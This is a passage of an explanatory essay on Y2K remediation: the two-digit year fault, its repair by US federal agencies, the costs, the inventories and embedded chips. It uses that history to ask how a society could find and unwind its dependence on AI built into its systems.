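# Lessons from Y2K remediation for unwinding society's dependence on AI

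## What was the Y2K problem, and why compare it with AI?

The year 2000 problem (Y2K) was a fault in the way computers stored dates. From the 1960s on, programmers mostly recorded a year by its last two digits, so that 1967 became 67, and their programs assumed that the first two were 19, which would stop being true on 1 January 2000. In the late 1990s, governments and companies across the world searched their computers for two-digit years and repaired, replaced or retired the systems that would mishandle dates from 2000 on. This work is called Y2K remediation. *The Origin of the Year 2000 Date Problem* (Kingsford and Dunn, 1999) cites forecasts that it would cost between $200 billion and $800 billion.

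Y2K remediation was unusual because nearly every large organisation had to look for the same flaw against the same deadline, and many kept records as they went. It is therefore a reasonable place to start when asking how hard it would be for a society to reduce its reliance on artificial intelligence, if it had come to rely on AI as heavily as it relied on computers in 1999.

### One subtraction

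Zachary Loeb's *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, explains the fault using a program that calculates the age of a person born in 1950. In 1999, a program with two-digit years subtracts 50 from 99 and correctly gets 49. In 2000, it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets -50.

What happened next depended on the program. It might carry on unharmed, because plenty of software stores dates without doing anything important with them. It might accept -50 as an age and write it to a database, where other programs would pick it up, or it might stop. Loeb stresses that it was nearly impossible to predict which a given system would do. This unpredictability probably did more than the fault itself to make Y2K expensive, because nobody could safely skip a system just because it looked harmless.

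Some of the damage occurred before 2000. In March 1998, Gene Dodaro, a senior official at the General Accounting Office (the audit office of the US Congress), told two House subcommittees about a case of corrupted data (Dodaro 1998, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*). A system at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, had miscalculated a date and removed 90,000 items from its active inventory. Correcting the error took 400 hours of work. The Pentagon's Global Command Control System, which commanders use to see the state of a battlefield, failed outright when testers set its date forward to 2000.

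### Why two digits

The usual explanation for two-digit years is that they saved money. Memory was expensive in the 1960s, and Loeb says dropping two characters from every date was a simple way to use less of it. Dodaro gave Congress the same reason. Kingsford and Dunn quote an estimate that a typical organisation saved over $1 million per gigabyte of storage between 1963 and 1992.

Kingsford and Dunn, who both worked in computing in Australia, doubt that saving storage was the main reason for two-digit years. People wrote years this way long before they had computers. The prospectors of the 1849 gold rush were "Forty-Niners", and the handwritten accounts of a small Australian business from the 1890s run from 98 to 99 to 00 without any sign of trouble. More tellingly, a programmer who wanted to save space had a better method. Stored as binary numbers, a day needs 5 bits, a month 4 and a four-digit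 year 14. Even with each number rounded up to whole bytes, the full date takes four bytes, compared with six for the usual six text characters. Programmers of the period had the skill to do this but rarely did. The industry veterans Kingsford and Dunn consulted said they hadn't thought much about dates, and none remembered anyone choosing two digits to save storage.

That last piece of evidence is weak. Kingsford and Dunn concede that their informants were a tiny fraction of the people involved and were recalling decisions made some thirty years earlier. A few defence organisations and car makers cut the year to a single digit in the 1970s, which suggests that storage was scarce in some places. But the binary argument is hard to rebut, and habit was probably the main cause, with the cost of storage making the habit look sensible. On either account, nobody chose the outcome, which came from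 a very large number of people each making a small decision about a date field, sometimes without noticing.

Standards bodies then formalized the use of two-digit years. According to a timeline in Time magazine, the White House told the National Bureau of Standards in 1967 to settle how computers should record dates, and the bureau kept two-digit years under pressure from the Pentagon. Its standard, *FIPS PUB 4, Calendar Date* (1968), governed data exchanged between federal agencies and only encouraged them to use the same format internally. Loeb quotes its rule that a date should have six digits, with a longer year permitted where the data covered more than one century.

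The draft industry standard released for public comment in January 1970, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange* (1970), made two-digit years the rule and four-digit years the exception. The finished standard, ANSI X3.30-1971, specified four-digit years but let users shorten them to two digits or even one. (Loeb describes both the federal and the industry standard as specifying six-digit dates, which fits the federal one better.) The National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988) still contained the option to shorten, less than twelve years before the deadline. Its replacement, NIST's *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange* (1998), was expressly meant to smooth the changeover, but it took effect in November 1998, when agencies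 had about thirteen months left.

### Bemer's warnings

Robert Bemer, an American programmer who helped create the business programming language COBOL and the ASCII character code, is most often credited with foreseeing the problem. His first published warning was one sentence in *What's the Date?* (1971), a short article in the *Honeywell Computer Journal* about the new date standards. Bemer listed the options for shortening the year and added that "extreme caution should be exercised" when using them for machine processing, but he did not mention the year 2000.

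Eight years later he did, in *Time and the Computer* (1979), an article for the hobbyist and business magazine *Interface Age* that is mostly a practical guide to calendar arithmetic. Bemer told programmers to keep all four digits of the year unless they took extreme care, because otherwise "the program may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". He also described how using a date in a program can create a fault that stays hidden for years. For example, a programmer in the 1970s who needs the number 7, for the days in a week, might take it from the third digit of the year. The program works until 1980, when that digit becomes 8.

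Bemer came to his warning about two-digit years by stages, though Time dates his campaign for four-digit years to 1960. His own papers include a directive he drafted at General Electric in July 1970 to convert his division's files to the format YYMMDD, which has two digits for the year. His main concern then was the order of the elements, since a date written year first is easy to sort. Six months later, arguing with a standards committee about still shorter formats, he wrote that the saving from dropping one more character was "zilch" compared with the cost of possible confusion.

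It is also uncertain whether people heeded the warnings. In *Bob Bemer* (2004), an obituary in The Independent, the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly wrote that Bemer's 1979 article seemed to have gone unheeded, but added that this might turn out to be wrong. Kingsford and Dunn have some evidence that warnings were ignored. A student who raised the problem in a computing class in 1974 was met with silence and then laughter. A practitioner who tried to sell a tool for fixing it in 1983 found no buyers. In 1991 a large consulting firm delivered a system with two-digit years to an American retail chain, and both sides were satisfied. The developer of a system built in 1997 told Kingsford and Dunn that it had two-digit years because they "just looked alright". The US House of Representatives held its first hearing on the subject in 1996, seventeen years after Bemer published the date of the failure.

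### Dependence without use

Y2K could cause nuisances such as a wrong age in a database, but it became a matter for presidents because by the 1990s power supply, banking, transport and government all relied on computers and on one another. Dodaro's testimony gives the example of benefit payments to American veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs had to send data to the Treasury, which had to exchange data with banks, before a cheque could reach anyone. A fault at any point would leave veterans without their money, even those who had never used a computer.

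Airline representatives told the Federal Aviation Administration that repairing their own computers would be irrelevant if the agency did not repair its own, because no flights would leave the ground. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected the safety systems of power stations to work, but thought that if several lesser systems failed together, a plant could, at worst, be forced to shut down. The problem could also affect embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment that people don't usually think of as a computer. Dodaro mentioned heating units, card-operated doors and medical devices.

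These were forecasts, and Dodaro was pressing for faster work, so the list leans towards bad cases. The dependence itself was not in dispute. "As a society, we in this country have become dependent on computers," Assistant Secretary of Defense Emmett Paige Jr. told the 1996 hearing. Loeb, who quotes Paige, argues that this dependence came from a great many unseen background systems and the choices their builders had made, and had little to do with how any particular person used a computer.

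Bemer had worried about this too. In a talk in Copenhagen in August 1973, he sorted the uses of computers into three groups by how much they left to people. Some only advise, some produce results that a person uses to make a decision, and some act by themselves unless a person steps in quickly enough. He thought the last group needed the most care, but he also noticed that the human decision in the second group was often "perfunctory or mindless". He retold a press report about a patient who died in a hospital that monitored patients by computer. The program was correct, but the machine broke down, and nobody had checked whether a repair engineer would be available over the weekend.

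### The case for comparing AI

Loeb's essay, published in May 2026, compares this history with the adoption of AI. Loeb says public debate about AI focuses on extinction, surveillance states and mass unemployment, which may distract from duller dangers. People built two-digit years into the world's computers through many ordinary decisions, to improve efficiency and keep costs low. They are now adding AI to daily procedures for the same reasons, in finance, telecommunications, oil and gas, and other industries. If that continues, people who refuse to use AI will come to depend on it anyway, much as people without computers depended on them in 1999.

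Loeb describes what can usefully be called embedded AI, meaning AI built into the systems and routines an organisation uses to do its work, whether or not its users see it. The term covers far more than AI on chips. For example, a bank that uses a model to sort loan applications has embedded AI, even if the applicants and most of the staff don't know about it.

This argument is suggestive rather than conclusive. Loeb gives examples of AI in infrastructure but does not measure how deeply it is embedded, and asks which innocuous technical standards of today will cause trouble in thirty years without naming a candidate. Y2K was also an easier problem, because it was a single fault that anyone could explain with a subtraction, and it came with a date. Dependence on AI has no such simple fault and no deadline. The way dependence builds up does carry over, and Kingsford and Dunn's version of that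 history is, if anything, more troubling than Loeb's. Somebody has to approve a decision made to save money, so it tends to leave a record, but a choice that "just looked alright" leaves nothing for an organisation to consult if it later wants to know where it relies on AI.

### Repair, substitution and removal

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that replacing people with AI bit by bit could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This worry is much more serious if the resulting dependence on AI is hard to reverse.

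"Reversing" can mean several things, though, and some are much harder than others. Suppose a driver's satellite navigation device keeps sending the car down a closed road. Downloading a corrected map is repair, which fixes the fault and keeps the technology. Buying another maker's device is substitution, which frees the driver from the first company but not from reliance on satellite navigation. Removal means finding the route without the device, which works only if there is a paper map in the car and the driver can still read one. The map and the ability to read it are examples of fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, records and tools needed to do a task without the system that normally does it.

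Y2K work was mostly repair. In mid-February 1998, according to Dodaro, US federal agencies still had over 3,500 mission-critical systems (those whose failure would stop an agency from doing its main work) to repair and over 1,100 to replace, or about three repairs for every replacement. Replacing a system generally meant substituting a newer computer system. Dodaro's testimony treated manual work as a misfortune that might follow a failure. If the veterans' payment system broke down, for example, staff might have to process the cheques by hand. The agencies wanted their computers to keep working after 1999 so that they could go on depending on them.

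Unwinding, in the sense of reducing dependence on AI across many organisations, would mean substitution or removal, depending on the complaint. If too many organisations rely on one company's model, switching some of them to another model would help. If people no longer do the work or make the decisions, switching to a different or better model would not help. Only removal would address that complaint, and Y2K offers less guidance on removal than on the other options.

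The comparison holds better for the earlier stages of the work, because nobody can repair, replace or remove a system without first finding it. Before anyone changed a date, Bemer's draft directive of 1970 called for a survey of every use of date fields in the division's files and in the software it supplied to customers, and for a master list of the results.

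## How were the systems repaired, and what did it cost?

Y2K teams in the 1990s surveyed their systems before changing them, much as Bemer had proposed in 1970. In September 1997 Dodaro's office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), published a guide that divided the job into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervised the US federal agencies' Y2K work, set its deadlines by the same phases. GAO's staff considered the problem "not technically challenging", but the number of systems and the connections between them made it difficult.

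### The five phases

GAO made managers responsible for awareness. It wanted senior executives to accept that Y2K threatened their agency's main work and was not just a matter for the computer department. It also wanted them to appoint a programme manager and set up a council that could quickly settle disputes over whose systems came first.

During assessment, an agency listed its systems (few started with a complete list) and decided what to do with each one. GAO assumed that some agencies would lack the time or staff to fix everything, so it told them to sort their systems into those they had to fix, those they should fix, and those that could wait. It also told them to mark any they couldn't repair because the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, was missing.

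During the renovation phase, programmers converted, replaced or shut down systems. They often also had to write "bridges", small programs that translate dates passed between repaired and unrepaired systems.

In 1997, GAO expected validation, which meant testing, to take more than half of the money and over a year of work on mission-critical systems. That was a planning figure, not a measurement, but the reasoning behind it is convincing. Correcting one date calculation is easy, but the corrected program then has to work with dozens of others, some of which have also just changed, and any change may have introduced a new error. GAO's guide describes a sequence developed by IBM, in which testers try one program alone, then a group of related programs, then the whole system, and finally the system with live data. Some agencies could not switch off a working system to test it and might have to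 build a duplicate. GAO estimated that formal testing finds about 80 to 90 percent of software errors and that the rest turn up in use.

During implementation, agencies returned the repaired systems to service, sometimes running the old versions alongside them for safety. They couldn't change everything at once, so for a time they had to operate a mix of repaired and unrepaired systems.

One case shows why an agency's own report of readiness was not enough. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 54 systems belonging to outside Medicare contractors as compliant at the end of 1998, meaning that they could handle dates correctly on both sides of 2000. An independent contractor then reviewed them. None was ready, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 1999), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee.

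Much of this work would also be needed to remove a system, whether it contained a date fault or an AI model, because the organisation would still have to test whatever replaced it.

### Expansion and windowing

Programmers had two main ways to repair a two-digit year. The more thorough was date expansion, which gave every year four digits. The programmer widened the date field in each stored record, then changed every program, screen and report that used it. Other organisations that received the records also had to prepare, because a program written to read a six-character date would misread whatever followed an eight-character one. GAO warned that converting large databases took so long that agencies might want to do it off site.

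The cheaper method was windowing, which keeps the two-digit year and infers the century from a cut-off. With a cut-off of 30, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. For the person born in 1950 whose age came out as -50, the repaired program subtracts 1950 from 2000 and gets the correct age, 50.

Windowing was cheaper because it changed only the code that interpreted dates. The stored records and most of the forms and screens could stay as they were. Programmers still had to find every place where a program compared or subtracted dates, so windowing saved much less on assessment than on renovation.

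Two digits can distinguish only a hundred years, so when 2030 arrives, a program with this cut-off will read 30 as 1930 and give the same person's age as -20. It also fails immediately for anyone born before 1930, since it takes a birth year of 25 to mean 2025. Moving the cut-off to 40 delays the 2030 failure by ten years but makes the program misread every date from the 1930s. Windowing therefore postponed the fault, and some windowed systems failed years later when they reached their cut-offs. Postponement was reasonable for a program that its owner planned to scrap in 2005, as long as the plan was carried out.

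Organisations could also combine the methods. OMB reported in November 1997 that federal and state officials had agreed the previous month to use four-digit years in the data they exchanged. An agency could comply by keeping two-digit years in its own files and using a bridge to add the century to outgoing data. OMB counted both windowed and expanded systems as repaired or compliant, so its progress figures don't show how much of the federal repair was temporary.

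### The bill

The US federal government's costs are among the best documented. In OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999), issued on 14 December 1999, the agencies put their total at $8.38 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2000. They had spent $3.50 billion of that by the end of fiscal 1998. The rest was formally an estimate, but $4.13 billion of it, almost half the total, was for fiscal 1999. That year had ended in September, so most of the total covered money already spent.

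Forecasts of the cost had been wrong in both directions. The consultancy Gartner Group estimated in 1996 that the federal government would need $30 billion. In February 1997 OMB expected $2.3 billion, according to *Year 2000 solutions are fighting time and money* (1997), an article on the government technology news site Nextgov. Gartner's forecast was about 3.6 times the eventual total, and OMB's was too low by almost the same factor. OMB then raised its estimate repeatedly, to $3.9 billion in November 1997 and $6.8 billion in February 1999. OMB's *8th Quarterly Report* (1999) attributes most of the latest increase to testing, which had revealed that some systems needed more work, and to preparations in case systems failed.

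Costs also varied widely between agencies. The Treasury had 323 mission-critical systems and expected to spend $1.75 billion, while the Social Security Administration had 308 and expected to spend $39.5 million. The comparison is rough, because one "system" may be far larger than another and the totals include work on less important systems. Social Security had also started in 1989, and OMB's totals leave out spending before fiscal 1996, so some of the difference is probably money it had already spent. Some may also be savings from not having to hurry. By May 1997 Social Security had 71 percent of its systems ready, against 21 percent for the major agencies as a whole, according to Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997).

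The usual figure for U.S. spending on Y2K is $100 billion. It comes from *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department paper that estimated what businesses and governments would spend from 1995 to 2001. Brown and Campbell drew on several estimates they considered conservative, and said the total was hard to establish. The $100 billion came to about $365 per American, and spending peaked at around $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. Because they published in November 1999, the total includes a forecast for 2000 and 2001.

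John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, also cited the $100 billion figure publicly. He recalled that some consultants had forecast in 1996 that the United States would spend as much as $300 billion, according to Nextgov (1999). The same article reports that one large firm, the telephone company Bell Atlantic, spent close to $400 million.

The worldwide total is the least reliable of these numbers. According to Nextgov, Koskinen told reporters on the morning of 1 January 2000 that the world had spent $200 billion, half of it in the United States. Such a round sum, given so early, can't have been a careful count. It is at the bottom of the range of forecasts that Kingsford and Dunn had cited.

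American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so in 2026 dollars the federal government spent about $17 billion, the United States as a whole about $200 billion, Bell Atlantic about $800 million and the world perhaps $400 billion. American GDP was about $9.6 trillion in 1999, so the national total was about 1 percent of one year's output, spread over seven years. In the most expensive years, national spending was about 0.3 percent of GDP. Federal agencies spent less than 0.1 percent of one year's GDP in total. Koskinen's world figure was about 0.6 percent of world output in 1999. These sums were large, but a rich economy could pay them without much strain.

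Some of this spending would have happened anyway, because firms and agencies regularly replace old computers. OMB told agencies to leave out upgrades and replacements that were already due, so its total excludes, for example, $71.9 million that the Department of Transportation spent on replacing its HOST computers. Brown and Campbell were less strict, acknowledging that part of the $100 billion may have paid for equipment and software that firms would otherwise have bought a few years later. They thought the effect on productivity was difficult to estimate. Nobody can therefore confidently subtract the early purchases from the national figure.

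Both totals also leave out the cost of delaying other work, which appears in no Y2K budget. The Department of Agriculture stopped buying information technology worth more than $25,000 unless the purchase was an emergency or directly related to Y2K, and planned to keep this rule for two years. The Agency for International Development delayed a modernisation programme and planned to move at least $16.9 million, most of it from that programme, to Y2K work. In late 1999 many agencies banned changes to their systems for fear of undoing the repairs.

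### Staff, money and tools

Repairing old programs required people who understood old programming languages, and in April 1998 GAO reported that some agencies were struggling to find or keep them. In response, the government's personnel office let agencies rehire retired federal employees for Y2K work without the usual cut to their salary or military pension. Agencies could also pay whole groups of programmers a retention allowance of up to 10 percent of basic pay, or up to 25 percent with special approval, and could exclude essential staff from early retirement schemes. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), GAO's review of what the government had learned, reports that the Treasury said staffing had been a major obstacle at first, especially at the Internal Revenue Service, and that these incentives largely overcame it.

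OMB instead credited software tools that partly automated the repairs. In its comments on GAO's draft, it said these tools had removed the worry about a shortage of technicians. The two explanations could both be true, since tools that help each programmer do more also make it easier to manage with those who stay. But OMB was commenting on a programme it had supervised, and it didn't say how much time the tools saved. The tools were possible because programmers everywhere were looking for the same kind of fault, so a company could write one search tool and sell it to thousands of customers. A tool for finding where an organisation depends on AI would have no such uniform fault to look for.

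In October 1998, little more than a year before the deadline, Congress set aside $3.35 billion in contingent emergency funding, with $1.1 billion for defence and $2.25 billion for everything else. The total was equal to 40 percent of what the agencies eventually expected to spend on Y2K over five years. Koskinen said the fund helped agencies pay for needs they discovered late. The Treasury, which received about $651 million, said it would have failed to repair some of its critical systems without the fund and the freedom to reallocate its own money. Congress probably would not have provided so much without a fixed deadline, although the hundred or more committee hearings it held over four years must have helped too.

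### From 21 percent to 99.9 percent

In May 1997, when OMB began collecting quarterly reports, 21 percent of the major agencies' mission-critical systems were compliant. By mid-December 1999, 99.9 percent were, or 6,167 of 6,175. The remaining eight, six at the Department of Defense and two at the Department of Justice, were mostly administrative.

Progress between those dates was uneven. The figure slipped to 19 percent in August 1997, then rose to 27 percent in November, 35 percent the following February and 40 percent in May 1998. Willemssen then warned Congress that agencies would have to quadruple their pace, according to Nextgov's *GAO says agency systems headed for Y2K breakdown* (1998). Agency officials replied that the numbers would jump once they finished the many systems under renovation. They were largely right about the jump. The share of compliant systems rose by 5 percentage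 points between February and May 1998, but by 18 points between November 1998 and February 1999.

Willemssen still had good reason to worry. OMB had moved the deadline for putting repaired systems into service from November 1999 up to March, and the agencies missed it, reaching only 93 percent by mid-May. But they had more than seven months left to finish before the real deadline, so the early target, though missed, was probably more useful than a missed November one would have been.

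The percentages need careful reading because the agencies' count of mission-critical systems fell from 8,589 in November 1997 to 6,175 two years later. OMB let each agency decide which of its systems were critical, so an agency could improve its score by reclassifying an unfinished system as non-critical. OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* explains a fall of 514 in early 1998 by saying that senior managers had reconsidered their priorities. Such reclassification probably didn't distort the final result much. By December 1999 the agencies had also completed more than 97 percent of their non-critical systems, so a system dropped from the critical list was very likely repaired in the end.

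The work also took longer than the 31 months between the first and last of these reports. Several agencies had started Y2K projects by 1995, and even Social Security, the earliest to start, still had more than a quarter of its systems to finish in 1997.

### How many systems did agencies retire?

Retirement is the closest thing in these records to removal, so the split between repair, replacement and retirement matters more here than the overall score. In the agencies' first full breakdown, from August 1997, they were repairing 62 percent of their mission-critical systems, replacing 13 percent and retiring 5 percent. The remaining 19 percent were already compliant. Of the systems that needed work, the agencies planned to repair almost four out of five and retire about one in sixteen.

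The table shows the same groups over time, as the agencies worked through them. By August 1998, OMB counted half of the systems as compliant. At every date in the table before December 1999, agencies were replacing or retiring about 18 to 30 percent of the unfinished systems and repairing the rest.

| Date | Mission-critical systems | Compliant | Under repair | Awaiting replacement | Awaiting retirement |
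|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | 8,562 | 19% | 62% | 13% | 5% |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% | 55% | 11% | 4% |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40% | 42% | 14% | 4% |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| February 1999 | 6,399 | 79% | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| May 1999 | 6,190 | 93% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9% | 3 systems | 4 systems | 1 system |

These figures show the work remaining at each date, so adding up the last column would count some systems several times. The counts also seem to exclude systems that had already gone out of use. The agencies probably retired a few hundred mission-critical systems in all, since the largest number awaiting retirement at any of these dates was about 430.

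The share of systems removed was at most five percent, and probably well below that, because some of the systems counted as retired were being replaced. The Agency for International Development listed its Financial Accounting and Control System for retirement, but according to OMB's *9th Quarterly Report* (1999), it planned to switch the system off only after two others had taken over its functions, which counts as substitution under the definitions used for AI. GAO's guide likewise told agencies to retire an old application after its replacement had passed its tests. Some retired systems may have been obsolete, with nobody needing the work they did, but the totals don't separate these from the rest.

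Sometimes replacement was the only option. A programmer can edit software, but OMB's reports treat a faulty embedded chip as something to replace. The District of Columbia counted over 63,000 pieces of equipment that might contain such chips, from traffic signals to defibrillators, and decided that 25,000 were critical and had to be replaced. By mid-December 1999 it had ordered all the replacements and had 30 left to install. That was fast for physical work, but it left the city as dependent on embedded chips as before.

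By early 1999, some agencies were also paying to repair old systems they had intended to replace, in case the new ones came late.

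## How did organisations find out what they depended on?

Before Y2K, no federal agency had a complete inventory of the information technology systems it used, what each one did and what each one depended on. Koskinen, the chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, made this point, and GAO repeated it in its 2000 review. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations to help countries share information, concluded that most organisations had also lacked a complete inventory. Neither claim came with a count, but the records of individual agencies support both.

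Without such a list, organisations had hidden dependencies, or systems they relied on but had not recorded or could not see. Some were in unlikely places. Martyn Thomas, who led international Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, recalled in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that Heathrow Airport told him it would have to close if its lifts failed.

### A late start at the Federal Aviation Administration

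The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began very late. GAO's *FAA Computer Systems* (1998), published in January, reported that the agency had appointed its first Y2K manager only six months earlier and did not know how big its problem was. Its inventory of mission-critical systems was incomplete, and it lacked central management for the work, an overall strategy for repairing and testing systems, and a schedule. More than 100 mission-critical systems still awaited assessment, according to Federal Computer Week's *GAO* (1998), although OMB had wanted agencies to finish their assessments by June 1997.

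After GAO's criticism, the FAA set up a Y2K office with authority over the whole agency. GAO's *FAA Systems* (1998) reported that by early August the FAA had largely worked out which systems needed repair and how to repair them. GAO still doubted that the FAA could finish in the 17 months left. The agency was then repairing 159 mission-critical systems, and its Y2K director, Ray Long, told a congressional subcommittee that it would have ample time to test them in 1999. Route Fifty's *FAA faces congressional criticism on status of agency's date code fixes* (1998) reported that Willemssen and Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's special committee on Y2K, were unimpressed.

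The resulting inventory was modest. The FAA kept it in a Microsoft Access file of about 10 megabytes on a workstation it already owned, according to Route Fifty's *Database helps agency supply answers on date code progress* (1998). Its one table had a row for each of 645 systems, 430 of them mission-critical, and 60 columns of facts about each.

By September 1999 GAO thought the FAA had made excellent progress, and the FAA later said that no Y2K fault had affected safety, service or capacity. So once somebody was in charge, a large agency needed roughly half a year to find out which of its systems had to change, and about another year to change most of them. That is encouraging, but the FAA could order its own staff to examine its own systems, and some other searches were slower. According to Dodaro, the US Air Force spent over 45 percent of its available time on awareness and assessment,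 although the Gartner Group advised spending no more than about a quarter.

### Old code

Organisations often did not know what was in their own software. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British group, and none was confident that they could rebuild the company's key systems without introducing errors. The usual explanation was that programmers had improved and corrected private copies of the software, written nothing down, and since left. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve and had written programs in the 1960s and 1970s, reportedly told Congress that he would have a terrible time working out what his own old programs did.

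Where the source code survived, programmers could scan it for dates. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem expected this to be hard to automate, because the world had an estimated 36 million programs in more than 500 languages. The tools improved faster than expected. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, consultants in 1996 quoted $1 to $2 to repair a line of business code and expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few cents.

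The other method was to set a system's clock forward and see what failed. Chrysler did this in 1997 at its Sterling Heights car plant, turning the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The machines that recorded working hours also failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. Chrysler's chairman said the test had produced "a lot of surprises". This method was especially useful because nobody had to know in advance that the doors depended on the date.

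The nearest equivalent for embedded AI would be to switch a model off for a day and see what stops working. That might also reveal dependencies nobody had thought to look for, but it would miss any that take longer than a day to cause trouble.

### How many embedded chips were faulty?

Nobody could scan the code in most embedded chips, and early estimates of how many would fail were alarming. According to a British government report quoted by Thomas, around 7 billion embedded systems were distributed worldwide in 1996. The report cited 1997 research in which about 5 percent of embedded systems failed Y2K tests. The failure rate was typically about 15 percent in factories and 50 to 80 percent for more sophisticated systems.

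In late 1998 and early 1999, the usual projection was that 2 to 3 percent of chips would be faulty, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent, or one chip in 100,000, which was at least 2,000 times lower. For 7 billion devices, the estimated number of faulty ones would fall from at least 140 million, and as many as 210 million, to 70,000.

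The main reason is that most of these devices have no use for the year. Jim Turley explained this to chip designers in December 1997, in *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled*. A lift controller may need to know the hour and the day of the week, because people use lifts differently at lunchtime and at weekends, but it behaves the same way every year. If it worked out the weekday from a wrong year, it might run its weekday programme on a Saturday. So Heathrow did depend on its lifts, but on Turley's account they were very unlikely to stop.

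Other chips could track the date but were used for tasks that didn't require it. The NZ Herald reported that in one New Zealand search, most of the suspect chips posed no threat because nothing used their date functions.

The early figures also counted faults that hardly mattered. In equipment with embedded chips, a Y2K "failure" often meant that the machine would keep working but give its operators some wrong information. The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that people too seldom asked "So what?" when they heard that a device was not ready. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) gives the example of a heart monitor at Cambridge University that would have put the wrong date on its tapes. The date made no difference because doctors interpreted each tape straight away and filed only their report.

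Some of the fall, though, may come from comparing different things. The early tests probably concentrated on equipment already under suspicion, while the 0.001 percent seems to describe chips in general. The food company Kraft found a rate in between. It tested 832 of the controllers that run its factory machinery and found that 10 percent used dates in some way. Of those, 4 percent had a fault, which makes about three controllers, or 0.4 percent of the total. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. It would have had about 150 faulty chips at Kraft's rate, but probably none at the Senate committee's final rate. Kraft's figure is likely to be the better guide for a company with heavy machinery.

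Organisations had to search for faulty chips even though few would fail, because the faulty ones looked like all the others. BP Exploration told its consultants that one error on its oil platforms, which would have caused significant disruption, justified its whole Y2K programme. Kraft classed every controller as mission-critical, because it would have to destroy any food that it could not prove it had cooked properly. Turley expected maintenance to be the awkward part. Embedded chips are hard to reach, and many hold their program in permanent memory, so an engineer may have to replace a whole circuit board to correct one date.

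Turley had the right answer a year before the 2 to 3 percent projections, though he reasoned from how the chips worked and had no test results. Organisations struggled partly because the people who understood the chips worked elsewhere. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, observed that specialist firms usually designed the embedded parts of power equipment and sold them to the equipment makers, who sold the finished product to the power companies. The expertise was therefore often outside the power industry. The New Zealand searchers had a more basic version of this problem. Their suspect chips came from many manufacturers, some of which had subcontracted the work to Singapore or Taiwan, so finding one bad chip did not help them recognise the next.

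### Asking partners and suppliers

Organisations had more success tracing the data they exchanged with others, because each exchange had someone at the other end who could help. The Department of Housing and Urban Development listed and described every connection between its systems and with outside partners, then ranked them by risk. It tested the riskiest connections, and all the external ones, with both current and future dates. The Department of Defense (1999) made each of its components responsible for having a complete set of formal agreements covering the connections of its critical systems. It also told the agency that ran its large computing centres to name the users who were not planning to sign test agreements. The agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, wrote to about 1.2 million doctors, hospitals and other providers. Its head said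 the agency had never communicated with them directly before.

Organisations also asked their suppliers, who were often unhelpful. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, sat on the committee that oversaw Cambridge University's inventory, which covered more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. Departments listed their systems, identified the critical ones, and tested them or wrote to the makers. Anderson called getting useful information from suppliers "a nightmare". Makers typically replied that they believed their products would work but could give no assurance, and the replies seemed to have been written by lawyers. British hospitals all had to send the same questions to the same manufacturers because the government's Medical Devices Agency had refused to collect the answers, saying it could not verify them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration did set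 up a shared database of medical equipment, which received about 317,000 inquiries in under 18 months.

The evasions left gaps in the inventory, and Cambridge's staff also made errors. One department listed two of the same instrument on the same page, one as compliant and the other as awaiting a call from the manufacturer. Some departments said they needed new PCs when others with the same model planned only to reset the date, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom. Anderson attributed most of these errors to opportunism and reasonably concluded that the survey overstated the problem.

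Suppliers had legal reasons to say little. According to the final report of the President's Council, which GAO summarises, companies feared liability for anything they said about whether a product worked, how they had tested it or what they had found. Competitors who wanted to pool their results also worried about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between rivals. Some companies simply did not want to help a competitor.

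Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in October 1998, only about fourteen months before the deadline. The act gave companies limited exemptions and protections so that they could share what they knew. Several large telephone companies then offered to share information with smaller ones. Electricity industry leaders held regional conferences to tell local distributors what they had learned about embedded chips, testing and contingency plans. The president of the Information Technology Association of America said that the act had helped businesses solve problems quickly. Most of this praise comes from the President's Council and a trade association, so it is hard to judge how much the act itself achieved.

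The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that most private organisations with detailed databases still kept them from outsiders, citing liability, security or commercial interest. This secrecy did the most harm for products such as medical devices, where one hospital's test result could save another from repeating the test. Confidential assessments of whole organisations, such as airports, were usually no more accurate than public information. A company trying to trace embedded AI would probably need information about individual products, because it may be unable to tell which model a supplier has built into a product.

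### Thin lines

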